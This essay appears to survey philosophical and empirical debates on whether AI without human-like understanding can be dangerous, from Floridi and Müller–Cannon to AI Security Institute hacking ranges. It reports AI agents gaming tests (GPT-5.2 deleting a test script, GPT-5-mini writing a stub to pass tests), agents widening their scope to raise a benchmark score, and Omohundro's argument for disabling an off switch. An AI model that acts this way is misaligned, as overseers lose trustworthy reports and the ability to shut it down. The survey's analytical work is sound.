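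Floridi has rejected fears of superintelligence for years. In a Financial Times article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he wrote that computers like Deep Blue lack "the intelligence even of a mouse". He agreed with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* he called true AI "utterly implausible". By 2025 he was comparing the "singularity", the idea that machines will improve themselves beyond human control, with astrology. He recommended mocking it, for instance by pointing to simple tasks that AI gets wrong.

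Floridi's own thesis weakens this reassurance. If a machine can win at chess and write essays without intelligence, we cannot learn what else it can do by comparing it with a mouse. He can still argue that machines are too limited to threaten humanity, but that claim can go out of date. In an example from his 2023 article, ChatGPT could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Three years later, a language model solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

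He does see serious danger, mainly in the companies that control AI. In the 2025 conversation he said that these companies answer to markets and hardly at all to society, and that they face too little competition for customers to discipline them. He added that the vast amounts of data they hold about people make manipulation easier. He fears that people will contentedly let others decide what they do, eat and enjoy, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Replying to a critic in Syndicate, he warned that AI can influence and mobilise people on an unprecedented scale, and that software may end up imposing rules on citizens that they never saw or agreed to.

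These harms require systems that act effectively for owners whom nobody can hold to account, but they don't require a machine to understand anything or to rebel. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Floridi therefore treats power as the main concern, though he gives more weight to who owns the machine than to what permissions it has.

### Van Lier's objections

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, thinks Floridi overlooked the user. ChatGPT writes only when someone prompts it, and it seldom writes anything good unless that person chooses the prompt well, notices mistakes and asks for changes. She concludes that the text comes from a "collaborative agent" made up of a model and a person who supervises it. This combined agent has intelligence because the person does.

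She grants that the model itself can generate text without understanding, so she and Floridi disagree mainly about what counts as part of the agent. She also limits her argument to the models of 2023, when a user had to read and correct each reply. People now give an agent one instruction and leave it to work for hours. The agents in the incident that Suleyman described had only a score to maximise. If the user's intelligence made the combination of user and model intelligent, the user now contributes much less of it.

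Van Lier also doubts that language models are agents in the full sense. She objects that Floridi and Sanders count anything that starts a change in its surroundings as an agent, so that a man and an earthquake both qualify. But that definition is only their starting point, and she doesn't discuss the three criteria they add to it. Those criteria rule out an earthquake, because it cannot revise its own rules, and Floridi excludes the sea wave on similar grounds.

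She herself proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". A hungry animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast. We can partly predict what it will do from the kind of animal it is, its history and its surroundings, but it can always depart from the pattern. She calls this "indeterminate determinability", a phrase from the philosopher Edmund Husserl.

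Van Lier leaves open whether a language model fits her account of agency. Its output is partly predictable and partly random, but she asks whether it can choose not to answer, and whether training counts as a personal history. Her hardest case is the self-driving laboratory, in which software forms hypotheses and a robot tests them. One could call it autonomous or say that people have automated a whole scientific routine.

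Philosophers still have not settled whether artificial systems are agents. Wong (2025) criticizes writers on AI, including Floridi, for assuming that these systems can act, and Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a tension between what "agent" means in computing and in philosophy. The answer affects how we treat a machine, since people repair a faulty tool but reason with a child who misbehaves, though it matters less to someone the machine may injure.

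### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) describes agency along five dimensions, which do not include consciousness. A system can therefore have more agency in some respects and less in others.

| Dimension | What it takes | An example with little or none | Why it matters for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and keeping to them when disturbed | Pocket calculator | Power-seeking requires it |
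| Autonomy | Starting its own activity and, at higher levels, learning from experience | Chatbot waiting for a prompt | Lets a system work against its users for long periods |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else carrying out the action | Language model that only produces text | Lets a system gather resources without human help |
| Planning | Linking decisions together over a long time | Chatbot that forgets each conversation | Overpowering humanity would probably require it |
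| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on its reasons | Bacterium | Unclear |

Goal-directedness is the basic dimension. A robot that chose its movements at random might need no help, but Dung would not call it an agent, because its activity would serve no purpose. The other four dimensions can vary independently of each other. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has very little efficacy but plans and reflects like anybody else.

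Dung also distinguishes a basic, habitual kind of goal pursuit from a more demanding kind, "goal-directed control". A habitual system has learned which actions usually work in which situations. A system with goal-directed control represents the possible outcomes and works out which action leads to the best one. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food, and then comes to dislike the food, will stop pressing if it was thinking of the outcome but may carry on if it was acting from habit. The difference matters for safety because a habitual system is likely to fail when circumstances change, while one that calculates outcomes can find another way to reach the same goal.

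Dung only partly agrees with Floridi that agency and intelligence are separate. Even a bacterium has some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so these need hardly any intelligence. But he thinks even the simplest planning and intentionality require a fair amount, and he expects long-term planning to increase with general intelligence. By "intelligence" he means something closer to problem-solving ability than to the understanding Floridi has in mind. If he is right, a mindless system can easily do local damage, but the danger that worries Bostrom and Russell, which involves long-term plans with many steps, comes only with high capability.

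He also cautions that a system without autonomy or efficacy could still be dangerous. People could stop it by refusing to prompt it or to carry out its suggestions, but they will do so only if they notice that something is wrong, and the system might deceive them. Some people might use it to kill or oppress others. It might also find ways to gain autonomy and efficacy over time.

### Drexler's pool of resources

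The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that intelligence is a resource for solving problems, and that people wrongly picture it as a being because the two come together in humans. People similarly confuse learning with doing. We call both a child who learns quickly and a capable adult intelligent, but an expert who can no longer form new memories can still do the work. Developers can separate learning from doing in machines by training a model on data they have selected, testing it, and then deploying a fixed version.

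Drexler sees present AI as a pool of models that people copy, combine and update, with no sign that the models will merge into a single entity. Self-improvement also seems less strange on this account, because AI research consists of many tasks, and AI can do more and more of them without any system redesigning its "self". He concludes that the key question is what we should do with AI, rather than what "it" will do with us.

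Floridi has also called AI a "reservoir of agency", in an article that Downes quotes. Drexler describes the same software as a reservoir of intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve problems. Floridi says "agency" instead because he reserves "intelligence" for understanding. They agree that the software is not a person.

Drexler admits in a footnote that powerful agents are possible and would pose security problems, but he thinks they add surprisingly little value, because other arrangements are just as capable and easier to manage. But firms have paid heavily for agents, because a system that finishes a job saves more labour than one that only gives advice. The fact that AI has not become a single entity doesn't help much either, since separate agents can co-ordinate, as those in Suleyman's incident did through a message board.

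### Scientist AI

The most detailed plan for intelligence without agency is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would have no goals to pursue in it. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it.

Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would not train it to imitate people or to win their approval, because they think such training may teach a system human goals or flattery. If a web page states that a drug is safe, Scientist AI should treat this as evidence that somebody wrote it, and consider whether the writer was right, mistaken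 or lying.

The system would also keep several theories in play instead of trusting the best one:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory), for every theory

Here P(theory | data) is the probability of a theory given the evidence, and the last term is the probability that the action causes harm if that theory is true. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and predicts no harm from an action, while another has a probability of 10% and predicts a 50% chance of harm. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would put the risk at zero, but the formula gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

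Nobody can list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the sum. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system safer as it grew more capable. This assumes that the network considers the true explanation or something near it.

Scientists could use such a system to choose between hypotheses. It could also monitor an ordinary AI agent, estimating the risk of each action the agent proposes and blocking any above a limit. With a limit of 1%, it would block the action in the example. This arrangement still includes an agent, and the non-agentic system must at least be able to recognise harm that the agent might disguise.

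### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can build an agent out of it. They ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program can automate this loop. The combined system has a goal even though the predictor still has none, and its plans are as good as the predictor's predictions. Developers made language-model agents in much the same way, from systems trained to predict text.

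Bengio and colleagues know about this danger, and a non-agentic design does remove one problem, since nobody has to worry that the predictor is secretly pursuing its own aim. But its safety then depends on who can query it, what they may ask, and whether anyone can steal a copy, because a thief could write the short program in an afternoon.

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world through its answers. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors who believe the forecast may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Developers would have to ensure that training never rewards the system for forecasts that come true because people have read them.

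### When a person supplies the agency

If a machine has no agency, its users can still supply it. In Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, a dangerous system has advanced capability, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. The last two properties could come from the people using the system. For example, an intelligence service could use a model that is brilliant at finding software flaws and writing propaganda but has no aims. The service's officers would decide whom to attack, when to wait and how to avoid notice. Together, the officers and the model would have all three properties, just as van Lier's collaborative agent has the intelligence that its model lacks.

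Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small-scale precedent. People spent years gathering intelligence and planning the attack, and the worm provided the technical capability without any understanding of Iran or nuclear weapons.

People have always misused powerful tools, but a single general model could help with hacking, propaganda and weapons research at once, and copying it costs almost nothing. A stronger reason to worry less about models without agency is that people are slow. A group that has to make every important decision can direct only so many operations, and police and rival states may detect its messages and purchases. An agent that plans for itself isn't limited in this way. People who want to use a capable model for conquest therefore have a strong reason to let it do the planning too, but they at least couldn't do so with a model that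 lacks agency.

It is also unclear how long a model could stay this skilled without learning to plan. Breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps that depend on one another, and a system that can do it unaided already has much of what Dung calls planning. A human who plans, working with a machine that has only skill, is therefore most plausible for attacks that people can divide into short tasks.

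### Which component to remove

The accounts suggest different places to intervene in a threat model.

| Component removed | How developers might do it | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like understanding | Nothing to do, if Floridi is right that it is absent | Everything an effective system can do |
| Learning during use | Train, test and then fix the model, as Drexler suggests | Misuse of fixed skills; faults that the tests missed |
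| Efficacy | Let people carry out every action | Deception and harmful advice; deliberate misuse |
| Autonomy | Make the system wait for a prompt | Misuse; a program that prompts it automatically |
| Long-term planning | Limit its memory and the length of its tasks | Fast accidents like Knight's; attacks that people plan |
| Goals of its own | Build a predictor such as Scientist AI | Misuse; wrong or self-fulfilling forecasts; conversion into an agent |

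An AI agent that writes and releases a new computer worm while pursuing some other task needs goal-directedness, planning and a network connection, and removing any of these would probably prevent the harm. A criminal who wants a worm, however, needs only a system that can find a flaw and write the code. Scientist AI could help find the flaw by answering which line of a program is most likely to be faulty. A software company would ask the same question to fix the program, so Scientist AI's developer would have to judge the person asking.

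## How far can a system get without human-like understanding?

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a machine without understanding can do local damage, as Knight's router did in 45 minutes. They disagree about how much further such a machine could go. If skill without understanding soon reaches a limit, capability alone is a reason to worry about computer worms and trading accidents, but hardly about humans losing control over the future.

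The danger a system poses might also be limited even if its skill is not, because a machine able to outwit humanity might be intelligent enough to notice that its goal was foolish and give it up.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard case for existential risk from the writings of Bostrom, Russell and others:

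1. The singularity claim: people may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if interpreted charitably, but only because "intelligence" changes meaning between them. The singularity claim concerns *general intelligence*, the kind people have, but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) uses the name "instrumentality thesis" for the idea that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and finds this idea in Russell's work and in Legg and Hutter's definition. An argument that switches meanings halfway proves nothing, so Müller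 and Cannon try to repair it by using one meaning throughout.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis would need new arguments. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and they sometimes change them. Even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that goal as pointless. A machine that far surpassed people in almost every field should be able to do the same.

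Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, already has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess program that can, and that works out that it would win more often if it had more computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to turn it off. Müller and Cannon reply that this program has changed its "frame", meaning what it treats as relevant to the problem. An adult playing chess with a small child changes frames by deciding that the point is to have fun and letting the child win.

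They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a Go program can widen its frame far enough to consider robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, they see no reason it could not widen it a little more and consider whether winning at Go matters so much.

They conclude that no single meaning of "intelligence" is both general enough to make the machine so dangerous and narrow enough to keep it from questioning its goal. But they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They also warn that they "could well be wrong somewhere". Even if they are right, they have found a fault in one argument that AI could cause extinction and have not shown a limit to what a machine without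 general intelligence can do.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He considers each of Müller and Cannon's four possible reasons why a superintelligent machine might keep a bad goal.

| Possible reason | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It cannot reflect on its goals | Ruled out by definition, since a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
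| It can reflect on them but does not | It probably would sometimes; how often may depend on its design |
| It reflects but never changes them | Nearly right, because it would change them only in special situations |
| It changes them but does not act on the new ones | Contradictory, because a machine's goals are whatever it acts towards |

His reply depends on why reflection would so rarely change a system's goals. A machine built to maximise paperclips might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard of what is better, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

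Häggström also describes a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip machine takes up ecosystem preservation, and promises it a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip machine agrees because doing so will result in more paperclips.

Häggström answers the example of the Go program in the same way. Müller and Cannon had complained that the program could apparently think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström replies that the program can consider both thoughts. But if "utility" means games won, the second thought is false, like the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, and a more intelligent program is less likely to believe false things.

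Häggström admits that the reply has a weak point. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure, Häggström answered that a machine that saw this could not have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal of that kind.

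The assumption would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but cannot rule it out. Even if they are, he notes, people might not be safe, because it might be morally better to replace them with something happier.

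He credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, in which a system's goal shifts as it reflects, then settles at one of a limited number of resting points. Developers could not freely choose such a system's goal, but they could try to start it near a resting point that is good for people. This seems more realistic than a machine that measures everything in paperclips, at least for systems trained on human writing.

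### Where the exchange stands

The main later reply, Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, supports Häggström. Dung points out that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care what they recommend. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Their view implies that a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

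Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, machines might acquire moral abilities by default as they become more capable. Dung answers that a machine could have moral abilities without being motivated to act on them. He adds that developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. For example, some programs trained to play video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended.

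He leaves open whether developers could also produce skill at a wide range of complex real-world tasks with almost any reward. If only certain rewards can do this, very capable systems could have only certain goals.

More recent critics dispute that intelligence is separate from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum post, accepts that intelligence does not guarantee human values but denies that a "dumb target" would survive open-ended reflection. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions a different premise, that most goals lead to a search for power. The objections to orthogonality may well be right about paperclips, but a machine whose values came from its own needs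 could be at least as dangerous as one with a silly goal.

The incident Suleyman described is a small piece of evidence about Müller and Cannon's argument. In their terms, the agents widened the frame from the benchmark to the network around it, but by his account they did so to raise the score rather than to ask whether it was worth having. These agents were far from superintelligent, so a more capable system might behave differently. But the incident suggests that a system can widen its frame considerably without getting any better at judging whether its goal is worth pursuing.

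### What a general agent must contain

Brooks argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", and that a machine could therefore behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal picture of its surroundings. The Roomba works more or less like this. If very capable machines could work this way too, they might achieve a great deal without anything people would call understanding.

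*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit to this approach. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. An agent receives goals made up of several steps, or a choice between such goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either fix a faulty machine through a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

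They assume that the agent is competent, meaning that its chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside, how it was trained, or whether it is rational.

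The theorem is that the agent's choices are then enough to reconstruct how its world works. The error in each reconstructed probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The symbols have the following meanings.

- P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.
- n is the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. It must be more than 1.
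- δ (delta) is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent.

The proof works by giving the agent choices that reveal information about its environment. Suppose a door opens on some fraction of pushes, and you want to estimate that fraction from a robot's behaviour. You tell the robot either to ring a bell and then get the door to open on at most 50 of the next 100 pushes, or to flash a light and then get it to open on more than 50. If the door opens 70% of the time, a competent robot will flash the light. You repeat the instruction with 55 in place of 50, then 60, and so on. Somewhere near 70 the robot switches to the bell, so you can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time without asking the robot for the figure or looking inside it.

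For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate must handle goals about twice as long for the same accuracy. So if an agent is competent in this sense at very long tasks, it must have learned an accurate model of its world, even if it often fails.

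Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, so their results allow for machines like the Roomba that work without one. In an experiment, they trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but they could still recover a model with a low average error.

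The original theorem covers only agents that can see the whole state of their world and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. He also shows that the agent can be less general, needing to handle only a much smaller set of goals.

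Even so, real systems do not fully satisfy the conditions. The conditions require, for instance, that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes anything irreversible, such as a death. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, so we cannot use it to predict whether anyone will build an agent this competent.

The theorem also does not show that the agent understands anything. Richens and colleagues write that they have proved a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Block's enormous lookup table would also satisfy the theorem if it held a good enough action for every goal and situation.

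The result still counts against the idea that a machine could be generally capable without knowing anything about the world. A system that can carry out long and varied tasks must contain a good deal of accurate information about how its surroundings respond, whether or not we call this understanding. Such a model of the world could be used to make paperclips or to protect ecosystems. Richens and colleagues note that a planner can use it for any well-defined objective, which supports Häggström's claim that a machine could know the world very well and keep a foolish goal.

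The theorem does imply that if nobody can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be reliably good at long tasks there. Landgrebe and Smith could apply this limit to human society, which they think is too complex to model. But Richens and colleagues point out that it holds for natural agents as well as artificial ones, so people face it too. To outdo people in politics or war, a machine would need only a better model than theirs.

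### The trick that beat superhuman Go programs

For several years the best evidence that skill without understanding is limited came from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, though amateurs could easily beat their program. It won by setting up the capture of a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo failed to prevent. Human experts learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

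A novice can easily learn to defend against this trick, but a program that had played far more Go than any person, and could examine millions of positions before each move, failed to detect it in time.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. For one of them, KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training, after which KataGo never lost to the original attacking program. The researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%.

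Next they put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had met in training, but a new attacker beat it 81% of the time. They also tried a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame, but ring attacks beat that too. Searching further ahead helped the defenders but did not make them safe.

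In a discussion of the work under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer said the weakness persists because KataGo learns by playing against itself, and ring-shaped groups are rare in those games. These groups also have a huge number of variations, and what the program learns from ordinary positions does not carry over to them well enough. Another attack exploited a rule against repeating positions. The rule matters so seldom that KataGo's network makes the same predictions in those positions whichever version of the rule is in force. At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's vulnerability to such attacks among the imperfections of superhuman programs.

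The world-model theorem permits a similar gap. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and a perfect agent can handle goals of 51 steps, the error can be as large as 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore be badly wrong about rare events even if it is very good at nearly everything.

The Go result shows a limit on reliability more than on strength. KataGo still beats the best human players in ordinary games, and a weapon or a trading program with similar blind spots could do great harm before anybody found them. People also couldn't count on exploiting such blind spots to stop a dangerous machine. Wang and colleagues trained their program over many games against a copy of KataGo, and people facing a hostile system might have no copy to practise on.

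### Puzzles and proofs in 2026

A low score on Chollet's ARC tests used to be good evidence of a limit on what a system could do, but GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 has removed most of that evidence. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which is a sign of another kind of brittleness, since a person's score would be unlikely to fall by a third because the test stored their earlier thoughts differently. But engineers can correct a weakness in the set-up much faster than KataGo's developer has been able to correct that program's weakness in Go.

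AI systems also found proofs that settled several long-open mathematical problems in 2026. This is strong evidence against a low ceiling on what AI can do, because a system cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. The validity of a proof also does not depend on what readers imagine about the system that wrote it, whereas a sceptic may suspect that people read understanding into a chatbot's fluent conversation.

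The evidence is weaker for activities unlike mathematics. Mathematics has explicit rules and no opponent, and a failed attempt has few consequences. In Floridi's terms, it is more like chess than football. Despite its success in mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a test much closer to the harms people worry about.

### Zero Energy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well AI models can attack networks on their own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a way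 in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the test network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) notes that AISI had expected the test network to hold out "for a lot longer".

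The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that would normally make them refuse such work, and a set-up error gave them a head start. No security team was watching, and AISI has said that its ranges in general carry no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model has no need to avoid detection. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it.

Twelve successes out of 12 also leave some doubt about the true success rate. A model that succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 15. And because the model attacked the same network in every run, the results are weaker evidence about other networks than runs against 12 different networks would be.

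Despite these caveats, the results count against a low ceiling on what systems can do without human-like understanding. GPT-5.6 Sol also had no planted route to find, and it never succeeded. The newer models found routes that AISI had not planted, which is hard to explain as recall of a familiar solution. They did so less than eight months after a model first completed the weakly defended range.

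Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of security challenges that use real software and hardware. The results show both progress and a remaining limit.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row show a limit on what these two models, at least, could do. Oddly, in the other rows, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. This could be chance if there were few challenges at each level. It could also mean that experts' ratings of difficulty are a poor guide to which challenges a model will fail. In that case, it would be unsafe to assume that a model that fails at something simple must also fail at something dangerous.

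### Does the forecast depend on understanding?

Searle's followers, and Floridi, can accept these results and still say that the models understand nothing. But then a system without understanding can prove new theorems and break into a well-protected network, so its lack of understanding does not limit it to minor harm. Others can say that a system understands its surroundings, at least a little, if it contains an accurate model of them and uses that model to plan. If they are right, it is false that machines understand nothing. On either account, a machine's lack of human-like understanding does not show that it is too weak to be dangerous.

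The two explanations may still lead to different expectations about failures. If a model has no grasp of what it is doing, a repaired blind spot should keep coming back in slightly different forms, as it did in Go. If the model has some understanding, the repair should carry over to similar cases. Developers can test this by fixing one failure and then trying variations that are new to the model. The result would help a hospital decide whether to trust a model with its patients' records. It would help less in deciding whether to defend those records against the same model, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

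Systems may remain limited at tasks where it is hard to tell whether an attempt has worked, such as the open-ended research at which leading agents failed in Kapoor and colleagues' tests. It is fairly quick to check whether a theorem has been proved or a computer broken into, so a model can practise such tasks many times and learn from the results. A long campaign to gain political power gives much slower and less certain feedback. The evidence from 2026 is therefore much stronger for fast, technical harms than for a gradual takeover, though this difference comes from the kind of task and not from whether the machine has a mind.

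Anyone preparing for AI risks needs to know what a model can do, how often, at what cost and under what conditions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Organisations can do that without deciding whether GPT-6.2 Astra understood the network it broke into.

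## Does a machine pursue only the goals it was given?

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network because AISI had told it to. In Searle's and Samuel's view, the danger begins with whoever gives the order. This is convincing only if people decide what machines do. People decide nearly everything about a thermostat's behaviour when they set it to 20 degrees, but much less about a language-model agent's behaviour when they give it a task.

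### Four ways to end up deleting a test

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns trying to set up a server for storing code, then deleted the script that tested whether the server worked. This behaviour could have come from any of four sources, and the deletion alone does not show which.

| Source | How the deletion comes about | Who chose it | How to check |
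|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | A user says the test is out of date and asks the agent to delete it | The user | Withdraw the instruction, and the deletions stop |
| Trained objective | Training rewarded the model for passing tests, so it seeks passes, and a deleted test cannot fail | Developers chose the score, but not the deletion | Count a deleted test as a failure, and the model looks for another way to pass |
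| Learned habit | Deletions happened to score well in training, which made them more frequent | Nobody | The model deletes tests even when it gains nothing by passing |
| Instrumental goal | The agent works out that this test stands between it and a finished job | Nobody | The agent leaves the test alone when it has an easier way to finish |

"Programmed to" describes the written instruction well, but not the others. Developers who reward passing tests want working code. They don't ask for deletions, just as the factory owner didn't ask for a program that used up the safety margin.

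A trained objective and a learned habit are easy to confuse because both come from training. The objective is what training rewards, but the resulting model may not pursue it. The model may only have learned habits that used to earn the reward, as in Dung's example of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer likes.

An instrumental goal doesn't have to come up in training. When GPT-5-mini could not build some database software, it read the test file and wrote a stand-in program that gave the answers needed to pass the tests. The stand-in fitted those particular tests, so the model must have worked out at least some of the details during the task. It may still have learned in training to look for the tests when it was stuck.

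The remedies also differ. A better scoring rule may correct a trained objective, and further training may remove a habit. Instrumental goals are harder to prevent, because developers cannot list every obstacle an agent might decide to remove. Nobody had asked GPT-5.2 for the deletion, which rules out an instruction as the source. Azarm and colleagues did not trace the deletion to anything in training, so the other three sources remain possible.

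### Omohundro's argument

Deleting a test helps with very few goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that some other instrumental goals help with nearly all of them, so that very different systems would come to share them. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A goal-driven system chooses actions according to how well they serve its goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy or computing power.
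3. A system is unlikely to reach its goal if somebody turns it off or gives it a different one.
4. A system that can work this out will therefore tend to gather resources, protect itself and keep its goal as it is.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers counteracted them, not that they were urges like hunger. Zador and LeCun's point about natural selection is therefore not a rebuttal to his argument.

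Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that somebody turns it off first. Its overall chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Disabling the off switch would take time and effort, but would raise that chance to 85%. An agent that chooses whatever makes finishing most likely will disable the switch. But if the risk of being turned off is only 1%, its chance of finishing is about 89% without disabling the switch, so it will leave the switch alone.

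The strength of the tendency therefore depends on the task. An agent that has to run a business for ten years has much more to gain from money and from guarding against interference than one that will finish in five minutes. Designers can also weaken the tendency by penalising any attempt to touch the switch, the sort of counteraction Omohundro had in mind.

### How goal-directed does a system have to be?

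Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' 2022 list of counterarguments, objects that "goal-directed" is vague. In one exact sense, a goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which always takes the action it expects to score best on a fixed scale of outcomes. Such a system would have a reason to control anything that might help it. But no physical system can do all the calculations this requires, so every real system is what Grace calls a pseudo-agent, which tends to bring about some outcome without taking every opportunity to do so.

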